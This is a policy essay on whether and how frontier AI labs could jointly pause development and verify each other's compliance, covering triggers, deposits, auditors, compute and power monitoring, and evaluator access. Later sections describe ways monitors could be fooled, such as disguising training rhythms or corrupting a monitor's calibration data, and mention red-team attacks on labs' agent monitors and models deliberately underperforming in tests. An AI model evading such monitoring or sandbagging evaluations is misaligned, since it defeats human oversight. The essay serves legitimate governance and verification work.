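In its June 2026 essay about AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a further requirement, that a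 credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These are sensible terms to include, but the companies would disagree about the details.

### Filling in the terms

The simplest way to specify which work stops is to forbid training runs above a certain size, measured in arithmetic operations. A company can get around such a limit by putting the spare computing into reinforcement learning on a model it already has, or into thousands of small experiments that make its next large run more efficient. A rule about the purpose of the work would cover these activities, but somebody would have to judge that purpose. Anthropic's 14-day rule is of this kind, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between research on capabilities and the safety work it exempts. The line is unclear because a method that makes a model follow instructions more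 reliably counts as alignment research and also makes the model easier to sell. An agreement would probably need both a limit on the size of training runs and a list of exempt projects approved by an outsider.

The trigger for a standstill could be a date, an accident, a test result or a measured rate of progress. Nobody can dispute a date, but the danger may come before or after it. An accident is usually clear enough, but by then the harm has happened. Tests and measurements can give earlier warning, but companies can argue about them.

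Who decides on a halt matters as much as what triggers it. If the parties must agree unanimously, the company whose model failed can veto the halt. If any party can start one, a company that has fallen behind can stop the leaders whenever it likes. If each company decides for itself, the others are relying on its judgement. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. For other companies, Amodei would rather have an outsider decide. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified government agency to set capability thresholds, and regulators to be able to block training, internal use or release. He has not proposed values for the thresholds.

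If the halt has a fixed duration, investors and staff know when work will resume, but companies may be tempted to cheat near the end. A halt that lasts until a condition is met avoids this, though few companies would sign one if they thought the condition might take ten years to meet. The parties could compromise on a short, renewable term, but they would have to settle what happens if they disagree about renewal. If every company must agree to extend the halt, the most impatient one can end it. Requiring unanimous agreement to lift it would instead let any company prolong it, whether out of caution or because it profits from the delay.

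A developer could lift a halt by passing the test it had failed, or by arguing more broadly that its model was safe. Anthropic favours the broader approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. A single test is easier to judge, but a company can train a model to pass it without removing the danger.

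The most obvious penalty for cheating is to release the other parties from their promises. This is a weak threat if the cheat has already gained a lasting lead. In the earlier example, a company earned p = 10 a month by complying, d = 16 while its cheating stayed hidden and w = 11 after discovery, so patience alone could not keep it honest. A deposit could. Suppose each company hands an independent trustee an interest-bearing deposit B, which it forfeits on discovery. Complying then pays if

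B ≥ [d(1 − k^L) + wk^L − p] / [(1 − k)k^L].

With a monthly discount factor k of 0.95, the deposit must be at least 63 if discovery takes six months (L = 6), and 40 if it takes three. A deposit of 63 is a little over six months of a compliant company's earnings. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Using that monthly revenue for p gives a deposit of about $35 billion, more than a quarter of the cash the company held that September. Revenue is larger than earnings, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still far above any ordinary fine.

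### From a failed test to resumption

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, fills in more of these terms than any other proposal. It proposes five steps. First, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development on it. Other developers are then told of the failure and pause work on similar models. Next, researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place. Finally, the developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

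Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what obliges the other developers to stop. In a hypothetical case with three developers, A tests a half-trained model in March and finds that it could give a biology graduate serious help making a dangerous pathogen. B is two months behind with a similar model. C has one ready to sell in April.

In the voluntary version, A stops and says why, and whether the others stop depends on public pressure. B replies that it trains its model differently. C says that its own tests found nothing, and launches. A has lost its lead and publicly called its own model dangerous, so its managers have a reason to test less thoroughly, or later, next time. The pauses of 2026 went much the same way, since no competitor visibly held back a launch. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the voluntary version, because companies that decide separately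 have not made an agreement.

In the second version, the developers sign an agreement. A must notify B and C, and both must stop. A now has less to lose by being honest, because its rivals can't overtake it during the halt. But the halt would block C's launch, so C will ask whether A's testers used a fair method and whether C's own model is really "similar". If B were about to lose customers to C, it might welcome the halt and defend a doubtful result. Felstead considers this version the most exposed to antitrust law, because competitors would be promising one another to limit supply.

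Honest mistakes would also be a problem, because each one would stop every developer. Suppose the developers together test 20 models a year, of which one is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time. On average, it will catch 0.9 dangerous models a year and fail 0.95 safe ones (19 × 0.05), so just over half of all halts will be false alarms. If each halt lasts 60 days and none overlap, the developers will spend about 111 days a year at a standstill.

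Requiring a second failed test before the wider halt would make false alarms much rarer. If the two tests' errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one in 21 years, and the tests together would still catch 81% of dangerous models. Real tests often share flaws, so the improvement would be smaller. A could reasonably stop after the first failure and the others only after the second, which would give C perhaps a week or two of extra sales.

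In the third version, a single auditor runs the tests, and each developer agrees to stop if any developer's model fails. C can no longer say that A tested badly, and A can't avoid a bad result by not testing. The auditor could also announce a halt without naming the company whose model failed, which would hide A's progress from B and C. But the auditor depends on fees from the companies it examines, and it sees only the models they submit. If the contract requires a test only before release, A can use an untested model internally to write code for the next one. To prevent this, the auditor would also have to test during training and before internal use, and running three tests per model instead of one would roughly triple the false alarms. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend in court than a direct agreement, though one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output.

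In the fourth version, the law requires the tests and the halt. A regulator can stop A, B and C, and also a fourth company that never signed anything. Felstead notes that most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. But the rules would apply only where the legislature has power, and a list of tests written into law would soon be out of date. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. A regulator could also lift a halt too early under political pressure, or refuse to lift one because nobody wants to be blamed for the next accident.

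The legal version has the fewest gaps, but the companies cannot adopt it by themselves. Of the three versions they can adopt, the one with a shared auditor deals best with disputed results and the incentive not to look for danger.

### Promises that already depend on rivals

The three leading American developers have all published policies that refer to what other companies do. Some clauses in these policies would make a company hold back because of a rival, and others would let it take fewer precautions.

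In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The charter gave an example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, but left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values, was careful enough and was that close. The clause also would not help in a race between two companies that each believed they were ahead.

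The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, says OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These limits make the clause less permissive than critics sometimes suggest, but under it a rival's carelessness can only loosen OpenAI's standards.

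Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that some precautions do society little good unless all the relevant developers take them, and that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might therefore depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company did not say which rivals counted or what it would do once they had complied. Although the statement could be read as an offer to a willing rival, in practice it works as an escape clause.

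Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An advocate of the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The advocate nonetheless accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to stopping even if others did not.

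The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, in force since July, describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

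Anthropic has promised restraint if it is far ahead or if all its rivals are careful. In a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation that makes an agreement necessary, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that others create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Their approval is a real check on the chief executive, but the rule doesn't require anybody to stop.

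Even well-drafted promises to stop if a rival stops may not produce a standstill. If Anthropic and OpenAI each made such a promise, they could keep it by stopping together, but also by both carrying on, since neither would have stopped first. The companies could instead use what economists call an assurance contract. Each would sign the same undertaking and leave it with a trustee. Once every company on a list had signed, all of them would have to stop on the same date, and until then none would have to. This would solve the problem of who moves first and show which companies meant their offers.

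### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

Anthropic seemed to have reached a trigger of its own in the week of its flotation. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The claim comes from Anthropic's 10 November amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner (2026) compares the amendment with earlier versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 2 November, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. In the amendment, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

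The policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said in its documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model did not seem close to doing so. The second is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automated research plausibly did much to cause and that seems likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling.

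At the threshold, a doubled rate, developers would make two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and get three times as much out of it, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. Zinner writes that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. From the same baseline, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year (9 to the power of 1.97). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Rivals with money at stake would find it much harder to agree on such a number.

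Anthropic had also redefined the threshold on 8 July. Under the new wording, the company has not crossed it if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic gave a defensible reason, that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had been hard to put into practice. A standstill agreement would have to prevent a party from rewriting the trigger while its own results were approaching it.

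The policy did not require Anthropic to slow down once it had met the threshold. The company plans to take on ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment and safeguards more thoroughly. It must also publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer. The policy recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is far ahead would also be hard to invoke, given Amodei's view that the leading American developers are at most a few months apart.

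Anthropic slowed some work that autumn, but not because of the threshold. It disclosed the postponement of pre-training on 26 October, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei later said no incident had prompted the delay. The 14-day wait came on 30 November, and Diario TI reports that Amodei presented both measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, finds the wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from superintelligence, in which case six waits would add 84 days.

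Further duties may follow. UA.News reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that, before it met the threshold, Anthropic was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of AI development. But so far the company has kept training after reaching its most serious research threshold. Investors and rivals learned of this from a paragraph in a prospectus, and most of the forecasts behind the decision are not public.

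### Three halts in science

Scientists have agreed to stop dangerous work before, with mixed results. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit human embryos to make babies, though there was never a formal worldwide moratorium. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway, and announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018.

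| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 11 signers, who appealed to a small field | 39 researchers from the main laboratories | No list of parties |
| Leverage | Colleagues' opinion, with public funders behind it | Funders and governments that were considering limits | Reputation, and national law in some countries |
| Duration | About 7 months | 60 days planned, about a year in fact | Open-ended |
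| Exit rule | A conference that would set safety rules | Resume where the national authorities had set conditions | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement |
| Known breach | None during the halt | None during the halt | He's experiment |

Berg and his colleagues had the clearest way to end their pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed. Most could resume in laboratories with suitable containment, while a few remained off limits. In 1976 the American government turned this into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. Scientists who complied gave up one kind of experiment for a few months and could continue all their other work.

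Some money was at stake even then, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. But Genentech, the first well-known company to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976. The halt held when almost nobody had products to sell, so it is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars in monthly sales.

The influenza researchers are a closer parallel because they were competitors who already had striking results. They stopped new experiments but not publication, and the two disputed studies that had prompted the pause were published during it. The pause was meant to last sixty days, which was too short for governments to write safety rules, so the researchers extended it. When it ended in January 2013, researchers in some countries could start again, but those who worked in the United States or relied on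 American money still had to wait for the American government. They accepted this disadvantage because that government paid for their work. In 2014 it suspended funding for similar experiments, and it did not lift the suspension until the end of 2017. Frontier AI developers have no common funder of this kind.

He Jiankui's case shows that a penalty helps little if it comes too late. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, about a year after the gene-edited twins were born. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans but did not make them public. He also had no list of signatories to answer to and no clear test of "broad public agreement" to meet. He gained little from the breach, because other scientists condemned the work and he lost his post, whereas a developer that secretly trained a better model would have something valuable to keep.

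There are fewer frontier developers than the 39 researchers who paused their influenza work in 2012, so numbers alone should not prevent a halt. But the developers lack the common source of funding that kept the influenza pause in place, and a 60-day term, which proved too short in 2012, would probably be too short for them.

### When the halt ends

Some critics think even a well-kept halt would do harm once it ended. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers with only weaker models to study, push other research underground or abroad, and make a sudden jump in capability more likely. Chip factories would keep running and researchers would keep having ideas during the pause, so the first training run afterward could be far larger than the last one before it.

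Suppose the computing available for the largest training run doubles every six months, even during a halt, and developers stop large runs for a year. The table shows the largest run they could carry out under different rules for resuming, as a multiple of the largest run before the halt.

| Months since the halt began | No halt | Halt, then no limit | Halt, then doubling every 3 months | Halt, then doubling every 6 months |
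|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, as the halt ends | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 36 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 16 |

If the agreement simply expires, developers return to the old path at once. They jump from a model of size 1 to one of size 4, without building the model of size 2 in which they might have found a problem. The year may still have helped, because researchers had time to work on safety, but developers then take a riskier step than any they would otherwise have taken.

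With staged resumption, the agreement stays in force and the limit rises in steps. If the limit doubles every three months, developers catch up a year after the halt ends, passing through each size on the way. If it doubles every six months, they remain a year behind the old path for as long as the rule lasts. The Asilomar conference also replaced a ban with graded limits, but based them on danger rather than a timetable.

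A limit on size alone would not account for better methods. If researchers learned during the halt to get twice as much from the same computing power, the first run permitted afterwards would perform like one twice its size. Each step would therefore need a test as well. Amodei has suggested something similar for ordinary development, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Under his proposal, a model that reached a capability threshold would stop at a checkpoint until its developer had evidence of specific safety properties.

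Staged resumption is more demanding for the parties than the halt itself. At month 12 in the table, each developer has enough computing power for a training run of size 4 but is limited to size 1. At month 24, under the slower schedule, it has enough for size 16 but is limited to size 4. As unused capacity grows from 3 to 12, a company could gain more by breaking the agreement. Developers would probably buy chips more slowly if they expected years of limits, which would narrow the gap. But the deposits and inspections would have to continue until the catch-up ended, and companies that had agreed to one year without large training runs might be bound by the agreement for three.

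## How rivals could check that each has stopped

A company forfeits its deposit only if somebody discovers that it cheated, and how soon they do depends largely on how it cheated. Anyone can notice a new product. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves traces in electricity use, computing records and the memories of the people who worked on it. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time answering questions, as it does for customers. Internal deployment shows up mainly in the company's own access records. A better algorithm may leave little evidence, since developing it may take only an idea and some small experiments.

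The table runs from the most visible activity to the least.

| Activity | What an inspector would see | How a violator could explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | A new model on sale, or an old one that suddenly performs better | A routine update, or a preview for a few testers |
| Large training run | Thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and large files of saved parameters | Several small, permitted runs, or an exempt safety project |
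| Reinforcement learning | Heavy computing on an existing model, practice tasks and changed parameters | Service to customers, testing or safety training |
| Internal deployment | Staff and AI agents using an unreleased model | Safety testing, which most agreements would exempt |
| Research on better algorithms | Small experiments and new code | Maintenance, or work to make current products cheaper to run |

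The excuses become more believable further down the table because they are usually true. Every developer tests unreleased models and tries to reduce the cost of its products. An inspector who found staff using an unreleased model would have to read what they had asked it to do, and might still disagree with the company about what counts as safety work. An agreement that banned all training would be easier to check than one that exempted safety projects, because an inspector would only have to show that some training had occurred.

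A developer could disguise a new model by releasing it under an old model's name. To prevent this, the parties could register a hash of every model's parameters on the day the halt begins. Further training changes the parameters and therefore the hash, so inspectors would only have to confirm that the developer was running registered models. The hashes would also help detect reinforcement learning, but inspectors would need a reliable way to check what is in a chip's memory.

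### Counting the chips' work

Most proposals for verifying a halt focus on computing power, because training a frontier model from scratch takes a great many chips. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters they hold in memory, and developers record each training run in enough detail to show how it produced those parameters. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that each snapshot belongs to a declared run. Somebody also has to track chip sales so that nobody can secretly amass chips. Research on identifying a chip's work from physical traces still cites Shavit's paper, including *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

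Inspectors need to check only a small random sample of chips to have a good chance of detecting secret work. If a company secretly uses a tenth of its chips, inspectors who examine 30 have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of picking at least one that is doing the secret work. If it uses only one chip in a hundred, inspectors need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance, and these numbers hardly depend on the size of the fleet. But the calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the inspectors know where all the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats finding the chips as a separate problem from checking what known chips are doing.

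Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022. Together they perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 72 days. On a tenth of the chips, it would take about two years. Monthly inspections would provide at least two chances to catch the faster run and more than twenty to catch the slower one. In the earlier example, the other parties had between about two and ten months to discover a breach, depending on how patient the companies were.

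A run of 10^25 operations is much easier to hide. The whole fleet would finish it in about 35 hours, and a tenth of the fleet in just over two weeks, so the run could begin and end between two monthly visits. Training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, by outside estimates. The run would be too small to train a frontier model from scratch in 2026, but it could support a substantial round of reinforcement learning on an existing model, or the experiments needed to develop a better training method.

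Inspectors could also use compute accounting, which compares the work a developer declares with the work its chips could have done. Chips rarely run at full speed, because they wait for data and for one another, so inspectors have to estimate how much capacity was really idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this estimate among the unsolved problems. If the estimate is uncertain by 10%, a developer could hide the work of a tenth of its chips, enough to complete two runs of 10^25 operations every month. If researchers reduced the uncertainty to 1%, one hidden run of that size would take almost five months.

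Better algorithms change these figures in the violator's favour. In Anthropic's illustration for its research threshold, developers get three times as much out of the same computing each year as they did the year before. The next table assumes that this rate continues during a halt and that the fleet stays the same size.

| Time since the halt began | Operations needed to match a 5 × 10^26 run | On the whole fleet | On a tenth of the fleet |
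|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 × 10^26 | 72 days | 2 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 24 days | 8 months |
| 2 years | 5.6 × 10^25 | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 years | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.7 days | 27 days |

A fixed limit of 10^26 operations would forbid such a run for the first year, but after two years developers could train an equally good model within the limit. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to cut it by two-thirds every year, and it would cover more and more ordinary work. The halt might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers often need a large run to find out whether a method works at scale, but help from AI could speed it up again. Compute monitoring is therefore most useful against very large runs in the first year or two. It would miss most research on algorithms and much reinforcement learning and internal deployment.

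### What inspectors could use now

The methods closest to being ready depend on people. Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, describe six ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other methods use features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, or sensors such as power meters. A determined violator could probably evade these until research advances substantially. Baker and colleagues had in mind states that would go to great lengths to hide a violation. An American company is probably easier to check, since its employees can resign and talk, and a court can order it to produce documents.

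The chance that someone reports a breach depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each of them independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within three months is about 95%. With 50 people it is 53%, and with five it is 7%. In practice, employees influence one another, and managers would choose the ones they trusted most. Automation also makes secrecy easier. Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, so a secret project might need far fewer people than it would have a few years ago.

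*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and lets public bodies check their claims. The law already protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law itself. An employee who reported only that the company had broken a private agreement with its rivals might therefore get no protection. The parties could address this by promising in their employment contracts not to punish such reports.

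Inspectors could interview employees without waiting for anyone to come forward. For example, they could separately ask ten engineers what their team ran last month and compare the answers with the computing records. This works only if the company doesn't choose the engineers. Von Arx, who criticised OpenAI's restrictions on its assessors, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

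The records already exist, because a company needs them to share out its machines and control costs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what computing suppliers collect for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, chip types, the connections between chips, and power and network use. It also cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy using this kind of data from a research computing centre at MIT. Presumably nobody there was trying to hide anything, so the software would probably be less accurate against a company that was.

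A developer can falsify its own records more easily than a supplier's. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, so an auditor could compare Anthropic's logs with theirs. An auditor could not make this comparison for Google, which runs its own data centres.

A developer's internal monitoring may also have gaps. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies built these systems to catch misbehaving AI, and a manager with permission to edit the logs could probably defeat them more easily than an agent could.

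Satellite photographs can help to find undeclared data centres because they show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues regard them as a supplement to stronger methods. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the fleet of 200,000 chips draws about 280 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal. A tenth of the fleet draws 28 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. During a halt, the declared data centres would still be busy serving customers, and photographs couldn't show what else they were doing.

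### Methods that need more development

Power readings could reveal more than a photograph. In most large training runs, the chips calculate, exchange results, update the model and start again in step, so their electricity use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that reads a data centre's power at least twice a second, with software that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator claimed to be only answering users' requests and did nothing to disguise the training.

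Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that succeeded was varying the work in each cycle so much that the software could no longer detect the rhythm. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. The false-alarm rate for the longer check was 0.1%, or about one false alarm every 50 days if inspectors checked 20 data centres daily. In small experiments, hiding a run this way also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model, so the two-week run in the earlier example would take roughly four to eight weeks.

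The power figures come from simulations, and readings from real data centres may be messier. The method also detects training whether or not the agreement forbids it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. An AI company would struggle to pass off its training as climate simulation, but it could plausibly claim that it was training a small model for safety research. Loosely coordinated reinforcement learning may also lack the steady rhythm that the software uses to detect training.

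A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one that reads the electric current of a single chip and compares it with examples of declared work. One set of examples defines what declared work looks like, and another is used to choose the alarm threshold. When researchers left a legitimate kind of work out of both sets, the monitor raised false alarms, which an inspector would notice. When a little AI training got into the second set, the threshold rose and the monitor began to miss training. An ordinary test did not expose the fault, because the monitor still caught more than 99.66% of undisguised training. The company under inspection is the obvious source of the examples, so it would have an opportunity to disable the monitor.

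Inspectors could instead copy the data that passes between chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps for this purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) credits a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues with another network-level approach, and adds a design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later analysis on equipment both sides trust. The gateway design is still only a schematic. The recordings would show what the cluster did, but somebody would have to compare them with the developer's account, and they would not reveal any cluster the developer had not declared.

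Chips could provide the most detailed evidence. Some already have secure boot, which lets only approved software start, and confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and can certify which program is running. Inspectors could build on these features to make chips log their work. But the developer possesses the chips and might tamper with them. The inspectors would also have to trust the manufacturer. For most American developers, that largely means trusting Nvidia, but Google designs its own chips and would have to let outsiders examine them. Rival states would find it even harder to agree on whom to trust. Replacing or modifying hundreds of thousands of chips would probably take years, even after engineers had settled on a design.

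### What the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see

The six-member METR team at Anthropic, which has employee-like access and can publish without prior approval, is the closest so far to a resident inspector. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, although both had promised them editorial freedom in September. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Its talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October, and it announced the METR arrangement a week later. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports from firms it has not worked with before.

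Accounts differ on what METR may see. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. CNA says that Anthropic may remove similar categories of information from METR's publications. The difference would matter a good deal in a standstill, because a better algorithm may well show up in a model's architecture, and a team that could not see the architecture could hardly tell whether research on algorithms had stopped. METR could detect internal deployment more easily, since it works with many of the same internal tools as Anthropic's staff.

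OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. A year earlier, OpenAI had let several outside organisations read its models' reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming in tests but shows little about what else the company is training. The new programme goes further by giving METR saved versions of the model, records of its practice attempts and the company's monitoring data for a study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz. With this access, METR could tell whether the run had stopped, but not whether OpenAI had started another.

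Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also reports that OpenAI describes the work as less extensive than METR had proposed, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the companies' own announcements.

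Apollo's findings on whether models could covertly work against OpenAI will be useful, but they won't show whether the company has stopped any work. The published terms don't call for evaluators at either company to add up its computing use or certify a halt. To verify a halt, they would need a new brief and probably some colleagues who understand data centres.

Inspectors would also need more time. Mother Jones reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and eventually six. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators knew which incident they were looking into, whereas inspectors searching for a training run that the company denied would not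 know when it had taken place, or whether it existed.

### Inspection and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to be wary of inspectors, because the records that show whether a company has stopped training also show how it trains. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Negotiators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about a rival's progress can also make a race more dangerous.

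Observers would make it harder for employees to speak frankly. Banning observers from working at two labs would also be awkward in a standstill, because somebody has to compare the evidence from all the parties. One organisation could send a separate team to each company and let only a few senior people see all the findings.

A neutral auditor of this kind has a precedent. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the same pilot study of risks from AI agents, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four competitors trusted one outsider with secrets, although none of them had to show that it had stopped anything. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of their models' output for free.

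Other evaluators may depend more on the companies they examine. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent assessment, and Accenture will contribute another $1 billion. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. In The Korea Times, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang proposes rules like those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must have an outside auditor verify that assessment. Companies still pay their auditors, but a public board supervises the auditors.

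An auditor with access to every developer would also be an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Leaving as much of the evidence as possible inside the developers' own buildings would limit what spies could steal from an auditor.

The auditor could keep most of what it learns private and tell the other parties only that a company had complied, had broken the agreement or had not provided enough evidence. METR already does something similar when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. It read the full text of a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were sound (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing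 from the public version of Anthropic's report and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR's account of what it saw, and a competitor losing money every month because of a halt might want more evidence than that.

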